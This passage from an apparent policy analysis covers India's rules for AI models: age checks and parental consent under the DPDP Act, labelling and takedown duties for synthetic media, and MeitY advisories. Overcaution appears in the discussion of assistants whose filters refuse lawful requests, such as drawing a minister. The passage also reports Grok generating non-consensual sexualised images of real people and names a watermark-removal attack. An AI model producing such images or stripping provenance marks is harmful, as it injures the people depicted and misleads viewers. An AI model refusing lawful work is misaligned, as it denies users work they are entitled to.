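In all four of MeitY's examples in rule 10, either the child says she is a child or a parent opens the account for her. None covers a child who enters a false birth year to pass as an adult.

The provider cannot safely rely on a child's lie about their age. Section 9(1) applies even when the provider does not know that the user is a child, and section 8(1) makes the provider responsible for complying even if users fail in their own duties. However, no provision requires it to check every user's age, because the checks in rule 10 concern the parent. The Board will probably ask whether the provider took reasonable steps, but each company has to guess what those are.

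Asking users to declare their own age is the cheapest way to check it. Users give up almost no privacy and the method excludes no adults, but it mainly stops children who answer honestly. The law firm Economic Laws Practice says the Act does not prohibit self-declaration, but warns that a company relying on it alone invites scrutiny. The firm suggests checking documents, estimating age from a person's face, or using outside identity services.

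Age prediction uses software to estimate a person's age from a photograph or from how they use a service. The US standards agency, NIST, tested software that works from photographs and in 2024 reported average errors of around three years for good systems. Errors of that size mean the software is not much help in telling a seventeen-year-old from a twenty-year-old. An Australian government trial in 2025 also found the estimates less dependable for people close to an age limit.

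Even a fairly accurate age-detection tool would make a lot of mistakes in India. Suppose 20 million of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users there are under 18, and a tool recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These figures are invented but not pessimistic. The tool would miss two million children and treat four million adults as children. It might do worse with people who mix Hindi and English, or with adults who write simple English because they are still learning it.

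Predicting age from conversations is a kind of behavioural monitoring, and some of the users monitored are children. The Fourth Schedule permits this monitoring as far as a provider needs it to confirm that a user is not a child. Once the software classifies a user as a child, the provider can't use this exemption to keep monitoring them.

Document checks are the most accurate of the three, although a child can borrow a document. They also intrude the most on privacy, because every adult has to identify herself to ask an assistant anything. Rule 8(3) makes this worse because, read literally, it requires the provider to keep the personal data it used for the check, perhaps including a scan of an identity card, for at least a year. People without suitable documents would lose access.

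A token that confirmed only that its holder was over eighteen would avoid most of the loss of privacy from age checks. Until such tokens are common, the least bad option is probably to have software estimate everyone's age and ask for proof only from people it flags as possible minors, though it would miss some children.

### What providers do now

Providers' measures for minors mostly follow company policy and foreign pressure, since section 9 does not bind them yet. OpenAI's terms have allowed users from age 13, with a parent's permission required until 18. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In January 2026, it began predicting ChatGPT users' ages. Anthropic has instead restricted Claude's consumer accounts to adults.

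These policies would not satisfy section 9 by themselves. A child who ticks a box to say that his mother agrees has not supplied verifiable consent. Linking two accounts comes closer, but the provider would still have to check that the second belongs to an identifiable adult. Stating an adults-only policy in the terms of service does not help a provider, because it does not keep children out.

Some campaigners think providers are already breaking the law. In March 2026 the National Human Rights Commission sent notices to MeitY and two other ministries after a complaint based on a think tank's report. LatestLY's *NHRC Issues Notices Over Alleged DPDP Act Violations* (2026) lists Gemini, Grok and Perplexity among the services that, according to the report, do not fully comply. The article wrongly describes duties on data tracking, server security and grievances as due immediately. The Act's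 duties on security and grievances start in May 2027, as does its parental consent requirement.

### Objections to parental consent

Gaur (2026) argues in *Protecting children in the digital age* that verifiable consent depends on digital awareness that many parents lack, and that parents often approve requests mechanically. Shared phones make this worse. If Kabir uses the assistant on Sunita's phone, in her account, his trigonometry questions appear to the provider to come from an adult.

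Gaur is right about consent, but section 9's bans on tracking and harmful processing do not depend on it. They protect even a child whose mother approved everything without reading it. Regulators can also act against companies that push people into clicking. *Dark Patterns And Data Protection* (Shambhunath, 2026) reports that the consumer protection authority fined the education company PhysicsWallah 500,000 rupees in June for manipulative design. There is no good solution for shared phones, because checking who is holding the phone before every question would be worse than the problem.

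Some parents would consent but can't prove who they are online. They may not have a smartphone or matching documents, or may not know what DigiLocker is. Their children would lose an assistant that richer classmates use. A school can help by offering its own assistant, since it can deal with parents in person, but the law offers very little to children who are out of school.

Kennedy (2026), in *What India's Online Child Safety Rules Must Get Right*, accepts that parental consent has a legitimate purpose, particularly for young children, but objects to making it the only route to access. The objection is strongest for older teenagers. A seventeen-year-old may want to ask about contraception or violence at home, the subjects on which she is least able to ask a parent's permission. Defenders of the rule can rightly reply that she has other sources of information and that a chatbot may give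 a frightened teenager bad advice, but a parent's approval does not improve that advice.

The rule could also backfire. Verifying parents is expensive, so some providers will ban minors. Some minors will then claim to be adults and get the adult version, with memory and advertisements switched on. They would have less protection than if the provider had been able to admit them as children.

The government could reduce this risk by using section 9(5) to let older teenagers use well-designed assistants without a parent's consent, while keeping the tracking ban in place. That seems better than applying the same consent rule to seventeen-year-olds and six-year-olds. It would also reward providers for building a safe version for teenagers, which the consent duty alone does not do.

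### Proposals on social media

The other proposals for protecting minors mainly concern social media and would have only a limited effect on assistants. The National Commission for Protection of Child Rights is drafting safety guidelines for social media and online gaming platforms. It held its last planned meeting with companies on 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Child rights body nears final draft of social media safety guidelines* (2026). A draft is likely in December. Hindustan Times' *VPNs complicate social media bans for children, favour ‘co-regulation’ framework* (2026) reports that a commission official favours "co-regulation" and thinks VPNs, which disguise a user's location, complicate outright bans.

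MeitY seems to be moving in the same direction. A consultation it held in August concluded that a blanket ban on social media for children would not be effective (Hindustan Times, *MeitY consultation says blanket social media ban for children won’t be effective*, 2026). In November, the Malayalam newspaper Siraj Daily reported that the government planned self-regulation for teenagers' social media use, with no age limit. The Supreme Court is separately examining minors' access to social media, according to Hindustan Times' *Who protects children already online?* (2026), so the government may not make the final decision.

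Guidelines for social media would probably not cover a stand-alone assistant, because it does not mainly connect users with each other. They could cover an assistant inside a social network, such as Grok on X. The commission has consulted Meta and Google, which both offer assistants as well as social platforms. If its guidelines cover only the social platforms, section 9 could be the only safeguard for a fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot.

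## What must an assistant refuse, label or remove?

The rules on realistic synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover users of every age, while the duties on children's data are not yet in force. An assistant must refuse to make certain fake images, video and sound, and must label other realistic ones. Its provider must take down unlawful material within hours of an official order or certain complaints. Most of these duties don't apply to an assistant that only writes text.

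An intermediary that breaks these rules risks losing its safe harbour. In August, almost six months after the rules took effect, some newspapers still wrongly called them proposals, including The New Indian Express in *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) and Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. According to an official statement that month, covered in ThePrint's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026), the amendments date from 10 February.

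### What counts as synthetic media

Content must meet every part of the definition in rule 2(1)(wa) to count as synthetically generated information (SGI). It must be audio, visual or both. Someone must have used a computer to create or alter it "artificially or algorithmically", which covers photo editors as well as generative models. It must appear real, authentic or true, and depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one.

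Most cases will depend on how real the content looks and what it shows. A watercolour of the student's chemistry teacher dancing at a wedding is not SGI, but a picture of the same scene that looks like a phone snapshot is. A lifelike picture of an empty mountainside probably isn't SGI, because it shows neither a person nor an event. A lifelike picture of a woman who does not exist is a harder case, but viewers could not tell her from a natural person, so an assistant should probably label the picture.

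Deora (2026), in *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India*, points out that the test is what viewers perceive, not which technology made the content. MeitY did not specify which viewers count. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates expects clear parody to fall outside the definition, but considers satire and re-enactments a grey area because people differ in what they take for real.

MeitY excluded three kinds of work:

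- routine, good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change or misrepresent the content
- good-faith preparation of documents, slides, teaching materials and research, including templates and hypothetical examples, if no false document or false electronic record results
- use of a computer solely to improve things like accessibility, clarity or translation, without changing any material part of the original

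MeitY's FAQ on the amendment, *IT Act & Rules*, lists subtitles, audio descriptions and blurred number plates as examples of content that is not SGI. The exclusions depend more on the result than on the tool. For example, the same software can brighten a photograph of a political rally or fill its empty seats, but only the brightening is a routine edit.

### Plain text and forged documents

Plain text is not SGI because it is neither audio nor visual, as MeitY confirms in its published answers. Minister Jitin Prasada included text when he told Parliament in August about the threat from deepfakes, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), but his remark did not change the definition.

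A realistic AI-generated video of someone building a bomb is prohibited synthetically generated information (SGI), but written instructions for the same bomb are not SGI. Other laws and the general parts of the IT Rules still apply to the instructions, so a provider cannot safely treat the gap as permission.

JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) suggests that text-only output may fall within the rules if it results in a false document or false electronic record. The wording of the rules makes this doubtful. The phrase about false documents limits one of the exclusions from the definition, and content that does not qualify for an exclusion must still meet the definition for the rules to apply.

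The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a forged degree certificate is usually an image or a PDF with a crest and a signature, and so is visual. MeitY listed false documents among the SGI that assistants must block, and it treats fake certificates, forged identity cards and fake official letters as unlawful SGI, though a provider could still object that a certificate does not depict a person or an event. The remaining gap is for text alone, such as the wording of a bogus bank letter that a user will paste onto a letterhead herself. Forgery is a crime anyway, so an assistant should refuse if the user makes her purpose clear.

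### What an assistant must refuse to make

Rule 3(3) applies to intermediaries whose services can help people create, alter or spread SGI. They must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated filters, to stop users from making or sharing SGI that breaks the law. The rule lists four classes of prohibited SGI:

- sexual abuse of children, intimate images made or shared without consent, and content that is obscene, vulgar, indecent or invasive of privacy
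- false documents and false electronic records
- content relating to the making or buying of explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive

Parts of this list seem to go further than the criminal law. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a web series, that vulgar language is not necessarily obscene. If rule 3(3) bans a lifelike avatar just for swearing, MeitY may have prohibited something that Parliament did not. A court could avoid that problem by reading the four classes as examples of SGI that some other law already forbids. JSA and SCC Online (2026) describe them as prohibited in their own right, and a cautious provider would probably treat them that way too.

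False depictions of people will cause the most arguments. The picture of the chemistry teacher shows him doing something he never did, and his pupils might well believe it. The provider has to decide whether the picture is prohibited before it considers a label, because the labelling duty covers only SGI outside the prohibited classes. This counts against the argument that a provider may make the picture because a large "AI-generated" label prevents any deception.

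That reading would be harsh if "likely to deceive" covered every realistic picture of a real person in a place they have never been. A woman who asks for a picture of herself on a beach in Goa, to see whether she likes a dress, isn't trying to deceive anyone. A better test is probably whether people who come across the picture would form a false belief that matters. The beach picture would pass this test, but the teacher's would fail if, for example, he had told the school he was ill that day.

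A provider can look for unlawful requests in the prompt, any uploaded photographs and the output, but none of these reliably shows whether the person in a photograph agreed to its use. The rule requires reasonable measures, so one unlawful image that gets through should not by itself count as a breach. A provider that knows its filter fails for requests in Tamil and does nothing about it would have a much weaker defence.

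The provider must also tell its users about these rules at least once every three months, in English or one of 22 other languages. If its tools make SGI, it must add that misuse can lead to prosecution, suspension of the account and disclosure of the user's identity to a victim. According to SCC Online, disclosure is limited to cases where the law requires it, so the teacher could not get the student's name just by complaining, though JSA's summary could be read to suggest otherwise.

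### Labels, spoken disclosures and metadata

Lawful synthetically generated information (SGI) must have a label that viewers can easily notice or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the beginning. The provider must also embed permanent metadata in the file or use another technical method to record where the content came from. This record must include a unique identifier for the "computer resource" that made the content, as far as technically feasible.

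The identifier points to the tool, not the person who used it, but a provider that logs which account made which file could easily link it to that person. Deora notes that traceability raises privacy questions.

The provider may not help anyone alter, hide or remove these marks. MeitY gives "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" options as examples of what a service must not offer. A provider therefore could not sell a premium subscription that leaves off the label. An assistant may also break the rule if it crops the label out of a picture, but it can fix this by adding the label again.

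An image generator has to meet all these requirements. Its provider will struggle to decide which pictures look real enough to need a label, so the easiest policy is to label everything photographic but not drawings. Nishith Desai Associates warn that if companies label too much to protect themselves, people will stop noticing the labels.

The rule is harder to apply to voice mode. Synthetic voices can sound human, so read literally, the rule could treat every spoken reply as SGI that needs its own disclosure. That would be absurd for a user who has just pressed a button to talk to software, because the voice does not appear to her to be a real person's. But if the assistant phones a restaurant for her, the person who answers has no warning that the caller is software, so the assistant should say at the start of the call that it is an AI.

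An assistant that writes documents has the least to label, because most of its output is text and MeitY excluded documents prepared in good faith. It has difficulty recognising requests for forgeries. A manager who wants an experience letter for a former employee and a job applicant who wants the same letter about himself would make nearly identical requests. The assistant can reasonably draft the letter with blanks for the name and signature, because the exclusion covers templates, but it should refuse to copy a real company's seal.

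A social media intermediary with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetically generated information (SGI), check their answers by technical means, and label any SGI before publishing it. X, which offers Grok on its own network, therefore has duties both when Grok makes a picture and when a user posts it.

### Six requests

| Request | Response | Reason |
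|---|---|---|
| A cartoon of a cricketer as a tiger | Leave alone | Does not appear real |
| A realistic video of a minister announcing a bank closure that never happened | Refuse | Falsely depicts a real person in a way likely to deceive |
| A clone of the user's own voice reading her poem | Label | Realistic synthetic sound, but lawful |
| A degree certificate for someone who never graduated | Refuse | False document |
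| A wedding photograph with its colours corrected | Leave alone | Routine editing |
| A written summary of a report | Leave alone | Plain text |

Slightly different facts could change the answer in both the minister and voice cases. If a film-maker wants the minister to walk through an obviously futuristic Delhi, the video may look realistic without deceiving anyone, and a label should be enough. If the user asks for her uncle's voice saying he has been arrested and needs money, the assistant should refuse. An assistant often cannot tell whose voice is in a recording, so a careful provider would have the speaker read a new sentence aloud before cloning the voice.

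Subtitles on a minister's real speech are not synthetically generated information (SGI). If an assistant dubs the speech into Bengali in a copy of his voice, the exclusion for translation probably does not apply, because the assistant generates sound he never spoke. The dubbed speech would then need a spoken disclosure, and the assistant might have to refuse to produce an inaccurate translation because it would be a false statement in his name.

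### How well the marks survive copying

Metadata is much less permanent than the rule suggests. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and many apps strip metadata from uploaded pictures. A visible label stays in a screenshot, but cropping can remove it. Someone can also remove a spoken disclosure by cutting the first three seconds of the audio.

Even when the metadata is intact, platforms often ignore it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in a description they had to open. In a larger 2025 test by Indicator, a publication about online deception, several big platforms labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

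Both tests were done before India required large networks to check for SGI, so they are better evidence of how platforms behave when labelling is voluntary than of what platforms do in India today.

An invisible watermark, which a generator hides in an image's pixels, usually survives a screenshot and ordinary compression but is vulnerable to deliberate removal. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, published UnMarker, an attack that needs no knowledge of how a particular watermark works. After the attack, the best detection rate among the watermarks they tested was 43%.

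The marks will therefore work mainly on people who share a picture without thinking, who are probably most of those who spread any given fake. They won't stop a determined fraudster, who can also use a model running on his own computer that adds no marks. A provider that combines a visible label, metadata and an invisible watermark has done about as much as "technically feasible" can fairly require.

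### Deadlines for orders and complaints

The time an intermediary has to respond depends on who is asking and why.

| What the intermediary receives | Rule | Deadline | Before February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned government notice | 3(1)(d) | 3 hours | 36 hours |
| A complaint by or for the person shown, about nudity, a sexual act or impersonation, including morphed images | 3(2)(b) | 2 hours | 24 hours |
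| Most other requests to remove content listed in rule 3(1)(b) | 3(2)(a)(i), proviso | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| Other complaints | 3(2)(a)(i) | 7 days | 15 days |

The two-hour limit in rule 3(2)(b) applies to complaints from individuals, including complaints about impersonation. The rule already covered these complaints, and the Gazette text shows that the amendment changed only the number of hours. The police and other authorities use rule 3(1)(d), which allows three hours. Summaries disagree about the two-hour limit. JSA describes it as a deadline for certain law-enforcement requests, while Nishith Desai Associates mention sexual material and morphed images but not impersonation in general.

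The list in rule 3(1)(b) includes material that is obscene, harmful to children or deliberately misleading. The 36-hour limit applies to everything on the list except content that belongs to someone else, content that infringes intellectual property, and content whose only fault is that it breaks some other law. An illustrator who complains that an assistant has copied her drawing may therefore wait up to seven days.

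The deadline runs from when the intermediary receives the order or complaint, not from when somebody reads it. In MeitY's example, an intermediary that receives a notice at 11:00 must comply by 14:00. To meet such deadlines, a provider needs staff at night and on public holidays. Deora thinks only large platforms with automated systems can realistically meet them.

### Removing an answer that exists in one chat

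MeitY wrote these deadlines for content with a web address or other electronic location, which a government notice has had to identify since November 2025. An answer in a private chat has no location that an outsider could know. If the user creates a public link to the chat, the provider can disable the link within three hours, just as it could take down any other page.

The chemistry teacher has a better chance with his picture. The two-hour rule covers content that an intermediary stores as well as content it publishes, so it applies to the copy in the student's chat history. The teacher does not know whose account holds that copy, but if he has the original file, the provider may be able to use the file's unique identifier to find it. If he has only a screenshot, the provider would have to search its stored images for a match, which may be more than the "reasonable and practicable" measures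 the rule requires.

Once the provider has found the picture, it should block the student's access but keep the file, because rule 3(1)(g) requires intermediaries to preserve removed material for investigators for 180 days. The provider should also stop the assistant from making the picture again, since rule 3(3) requires it to prevent unlawful SGI as well as remove it. It has no control over copies on other pupils' phones, and the teacher would have to complain separately to every service that carries them.

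The IT Rules have no equivalent duty of prevention for text. If a court ordered the provider to remove the false claim about the dentist Dr Rao, the provider could satisfy the literal wording of rule 3(1)(d) by hiding the sentence in her patient's chat history. Dr Rao would do better to ask for an injunction that expressly requires the provider to stop the assistant from repeating the claim.

### From the 10% label to continuous labels

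MeitY's draft of October 2025 was stricter about labels but looser about almost everything else. It would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the picture, such as a band 108 pixels high across the full width of a 1,080-pixel square image. An audio disclosure would have had to take up the first 10% of the recording, or six seconds of a one-minute voice message.

The draft also defined SGI more broadly, without limiting it to sound and images, and had no exclusions for good-faith work. After companies and bodies such as Nasscom objected, MeitY narrowed the definition, added the exclusions and replaced the percentage with a requirement that labels be prominent. These were clear improvements. A fixed band would have spoiled many harmless pictures, and a small label can still be easy to see.

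But MeitY also added duties that the public had not seen in the October draft. According to JSA, that draft did not change the existing deadlines or expressly require technical measures to block unlawful SGI. Companies learned about the three-hour limit when MeitY published the final rules, ten days before they took effect.

MeitY published another set of draft amendments on 30 March 2026. On 21 April it added a proposal that labels on AI-generated content get a "continuous and clearly visible display" for as long as the content lasts. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) explains that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The ministry gave the public until 7 May to comment.

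This change would make little difference to still images, but it would help with video, because a ten-second clip cut from a longer video would still carry the label. It would not help with sound, because the replacement wording that Deccan Chronicle quotes applies to "a visual display". An audio recording would still need a disclosure only at the beginning, where it is easiest to cut. The wording also leaves unclear whether a half-hour news bulletin with one synthetic clip would need a label throughout.

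The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, opposes the proposal as ad hoc policymaking that creates unclear duties, according to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*. In its consultation submission, *India*, Amnesty International asks the government to withdraw the whole package.

Continuous labels remain a proposal as of December 2026. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported in August that MeitY might bring in a different part of the package separately, which suggests the label change was still pending. There is no sign that MeitY has notified the label change since.

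### The free-speech objection

Critics object to both the labels and the deadlines. Deora expects someone to challenge mandatory labels as compelled speech, but thinks courts may uphold them as protection against deception. Courts seem likely to do so, because a label tells viewers something true and does not stop anyone from publishing a lawful picture.

The deadlines are a more serious problem. Singh reports the worry that platforms with only a few hours to respond will rely on automated systems and take down parody, satire and political comment. Platforms also have a legal incentive to remove content. A Meta employee quoted in The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* said the company has to comply with government notices or lose its safe harbour. A platform that removes a lawful joke usually faces no penalty, and the amendment expressly confirms that removals made under the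 rules do not endanger its immunity.

According to Singh, officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. They are right, because a fake video of a riot or an intimate image can do most of its damage within hours. The rules also require a government notice to give reasons and come from an authorised senior officer, so a junior police officer cannot issue one.

This is a good reason for speed in emergencies, but rule 3(1)(d) also covers defamation and contempt of court, which are rarely as urgent and often depend on disputed facts. MeitY could have kept the three-hour deadline for violence and intimate images and allowed a day or two for everything else.

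The two-hour rule may prove worse for satire, though it has attracted less criticism. A politician's aide can complain on his behalf that a meme impersonates him, and the platform has two hours to decide whether it is impersonation or a joke. No court or official reviews the complaint first. MeitY could have left jokes about public figures under the 36-hour limit without making the rule less useful to victims of fake nudes.

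People whose posts are removed have recently gained some protection. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that users must get a copy of the government's notice to the platform, according to LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026). Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that the court read this duty into the IT Rules as a matter of natural justice. MeitY then issued an advisory asking platforms to share these notices with affected users. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, a separate power, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2 December 2026).

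None of this helps a cartoonist whose assistant refuses to draw a minister because its filter is too strict. The government has issued no notice for her to see, and she has no post that a court could restore. The IT Rules penalise a provider for making unlawful SGI too easily but not for refusing lawful requests, so she will probably have to try another assistant or draw the minister without one.

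## Do government advisories bind AI companies, and will a statute replace them?

The cartoonist's assistant may also refuse to draw a minister because MeitY sends its provider advisories, and in some of them the ministry has asked for more than the IT Rules require. These advisories probably create no legal duties of their own, but they can restate duties a company already has. Companies often comply even when the ministry goes further than the law.

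MeitY has proposed a rule that would oblige intermediaries to follow its advisories, but there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had notified the rule. An AI statute is further off, because the government has not even published its consultation paper yet.

### Gemini's answer about the prime minister

In February 2024 a journalist posted screenshots on X of Gemini, Google's assistant, answering whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. Storyboard18's *MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar reacts to Gemini AI's response to query* records Gemini's reply that people had accused him of "implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". Gemini was much more guarded when asked the same about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

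Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for electronics and information technology, called Gemini's answers about Modi "direct violations" of rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and of several criminal provisions, according to Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024). Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that "unreliable does not exempt you from law", The Tribune reported.

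His legal claim was weak. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of content that intermediaries must make reasonable efforts to keep off their services, and the closest item is misinformation that is patently false or misleading. Gemini's answer described an accusation that critics of Modi had in fact made. The complaint that Gemini treated the three leaders unequally was fairer, but the rule does not list political bias.

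### The two advisories of March 2024

A week later, on 1 March, MeitY sent intermediaries including Google and OpenAI an advisory titled *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It added to a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes. A general election was about to begin, and Chandrasekhar said he expected people to use misinformation and deepfakes to influence it, according to Swarajya. MeitY replaced the 1 March advisory on 15 March.

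| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content listed in rule 3(1)(b) or break the IT Act | The same, plus content that other laws forbid |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission, and a label warning of errors | The label only |
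| How to warn users | A "consent popup" is suggested | A pop-up or an equivalent |
| Terms of service | Must explain what happens to users who share unlawful content | Unchanged |
| Text, sound or images that could serve as misinformation or deepfakes | A permanent label or metadata that helps trace the source | The same, and it should also identify whoever alters the content |
| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | Dropped |

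The permission clause caused most of the problems. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory for establishing that a model was tested or reliable, and that MeitY did not explain how to apply for permission. Every generative model makes mistakes, and Google had just admitted that Gemini did, so on an ordinary reading of the clause Google needed the government's permission to keep offering Gemini.

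*India's nimble AI approach*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, reports that start-ups warned the requirement could put them out of business and favour large companies that can afford to comply. Chandrasekhar then said that MeitY was targeting large platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* reports that he and the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also said the advisory was not binding and only encouraged voluntary compliance. The advisory's text contained none of these assurances. It addressed "all intermediaries / platforms", demanded compliance "with immediate effect" and mentioned prosecution. A start-up's lawyer would have had to decide whether to rely on that text or on Chandrasekhar's posts on X, which have no legal effect.

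The second advisory was less demanding. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* lists the permission requirement and the status report as the two obligations that MeitY dropped. But JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* notes that the ministry also widened the definition of unlawful content and required more tracing of people who alter it. MeitY still did not define "unreliable", and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* concludes that the revised text applied to almost everyone in the AI business.

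MeitY sent the advisory to eight large platforms, but not to Adobe or the Indian AI companies Sarvam and Krutrim, according to Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*.

It is hard to tell how much the advisories changed what companies did. On 12 March 2024 Google announced limits on the election questions Gemini would answer in India. It had announced the same policy for American elections the previous December, so the Indian limits may not have been a response to the ministry, though they look like one. The label required very little change from providers, since the big assistants already carried warnings that they could make mistakes.

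The clause on bias was much harder to comply with, because a provider can reduce bias but can't promise that its assistant has none. Tripathy observes that nouns in most Indian languages have a gender, so a bias test designed for English may miss problems in Hindi, and that some biases appear only once people use a model in a particular setting.

### MeitY's letter to X about Grok

MeitY's dispute with X in January 2026 is better evidence of what a letter can achieve. Users had been asking Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and Grok could post them publicly. Anand, Mishra and Dubey's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* says the main targets were women and minors.

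On 2 January the ministry sent X a notice, rather than an advisory to the whole industry, accusing it of failing in its due diligence under existing rules. The ministry demanded a report on what X was doing about the images and warned that X would lose its safe harbour if it did not comply. It also told X to review Grok's technical design, governance and safety guardrails. The IT Rules did not mention AI model design at the time, because the synthetic media rules came six weeks later.

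X admitted its mistakes. It described how it moderated content and said it had removed images and suspended accounts, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok’s images*. MeitY called this answer "inadequate" because it dealt with images that Grok had already made. The ministry wanted to know how X would stop Grok from making more, including what data and filters it used.

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to use Grok's image tools in public replies, which drew complaints that it was charging for the abuse instead of ending it. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, even for subscribers.

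India's letter only partly explains X's response. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and authorities in the EU, Britain and Australia were also pressing X. The letter alone might have led only to the removals and suspensions.

MeitY's threat was also weaker than it sounded, because section 79 doesn't let the ministry cancel a company's safe harbour. A court decides whether safe harbour protects X when somebody sues or prosecutes X over a particular image. During the dispute, Supreme Court Observer wrote that X still had its immunity, and suggested that the government preferred letters to litigation because letters gave it more flexibility.

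Neither X nor MeitY had much reason to go to court. A judge might have ruled that X had no safe harbour for pictures made by its own software. But the judge might also have ruled that X was the originator of those pictures, which would have made it hard for MeitY to apply an intermediary's duties to Grok. The Calcutta High Court later provisionally found that OpenAI was the originator of ChatGPT's answers. X could satisfy MeitY by changing a feature that was already damaging its reputation, and it knew that the government has separate powers to block online content.

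### Does an advisory create a duty?

Lawyers who say that advisories are not binding argue mainly that a letter signed by an official has not gone through the steps required to make a rule. JSA adds that Indian courts have repeatedly held that advisories are not binding. JSA also notes that Rule 13 of the IT Rules lets MeitY issue guidance to publishers, but it is unclear whether the ministry has any such power over AI. The Internet Freedom Foundation goes further and says that MeitY has no power to issue general advisories under the Act or the Rules.

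The contrary argument is that an advisory doesn't need to create a duty that already exists. Tripathy describes much of the second advisory as an explanation of rule 3. On this view, a company that ignores the advisory may well break rule 3, and it loses its safe harbour because of that breach.

The two sides are mostly right about different clauses. The IT Rules already required intermediaries to act against unlawful content and to warn users about it in their terms of service. But MeitY overstated the duty when it told companies in the advisory to "ensure" that their AI tools did not permit unlawful content, because rule 3(1)(b) requires only "reasonable efforts". The clause on bias might have some support in rule 3(1)(n), the rule on constitutional rights that IndiaMart relied on. The demand for permission had no basis. Tripathy calls it arguably an overreach, since it amounted to a licensing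 system that the Act did not authorise.

In 2024 no rule required labels on AI-generated content, so MeitY's advisory only requested them. The February 2026 amendment made labels compulsory for realistic synthetic media but not for text, which the advisory also covers. A provider that labels pictures but not essays therefore follows the law while ignoring part of the advisory.

Suppose a company in Kochi launches an assistant in Malayalam and does not warn users that the assistant makes mistakes. The company has disregarded the advisory of 15 March, but it has probably not broken the law, because no rule requires the warning. If the assistant then helps users spread fake notices about a flood, the company may have failed to make reasonable efforts against misinformation. Although the advisory is not binding, a court could consider it when deciding what efforts were reasonable. The company's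 failure to take an easy precaution that MeitY had suggested two years earlier would count against it.

This works only if the company is an intermediary. MeitY addressed its letters to "intermediaries / platforms", but neither the Act nor the Rules define a platform. Tripathy, writing two years before the Calcutta ruling, assumed that ChatGPT was an intermediary. If OpenAI is an originator, it has no intermediary duties for MeitY to remind it of. The advisory could still affect a model developer indirectly, because intermediaries that rent its model may demand warranties, audits and indemnities in their contracts.

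In practice, MeitY expects companies to follow its advisories. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* accepts that the second advisory may be unenforceable by itself, but interprets officials' remarks as treating compliance as compulsory. MeitY has not let that advisory lapse. It described a later advisory on removing prohibited content as a continuation of the 15 March one, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms*.

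### The draft rule that would make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026, MeitY proposed making its advisories binding on intermediaries. Draft rule 3(4), in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's written advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines on how to carry out their duties, and would make compliance part of due diligence. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that a platform can currently contest an advisory or delay acting on it without any clearly defined consequence. Under the draft, doing so would put its safe harbour at risk.

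Under the limits MeitY included, each instruction would have to cite its legal basis, specify which intermediaries it covers and what they must do, and be consistent with the Act and the Rules. The March 2024 demand for permission would not have met these requirements, because MeitY could not have named a provision that let it license AI models. Tripathy notes that neither advisory cited the specific provision under which MeitY issued it, so the ministry would probably also have to reissue the 15 March advisory before that advisory could bind anyone.

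An instruction must concern duties that the Rules already impose, so TaxGuru, a legal news site, is slightly unfair to object that these conditions do not restrict the subjects MeitY can cover. But those duties are vague enough to give the ministry wide discretion. MeitY could sensibly specify by letter which filters satisfy rule 3(3) on unlawful synthetic media, and many providers would welcome the certainty. It could also write that an answer like Gemini's is "misleading" under rule 3(1)(b), which would give every assistant in India a legal reason to avoid the question.

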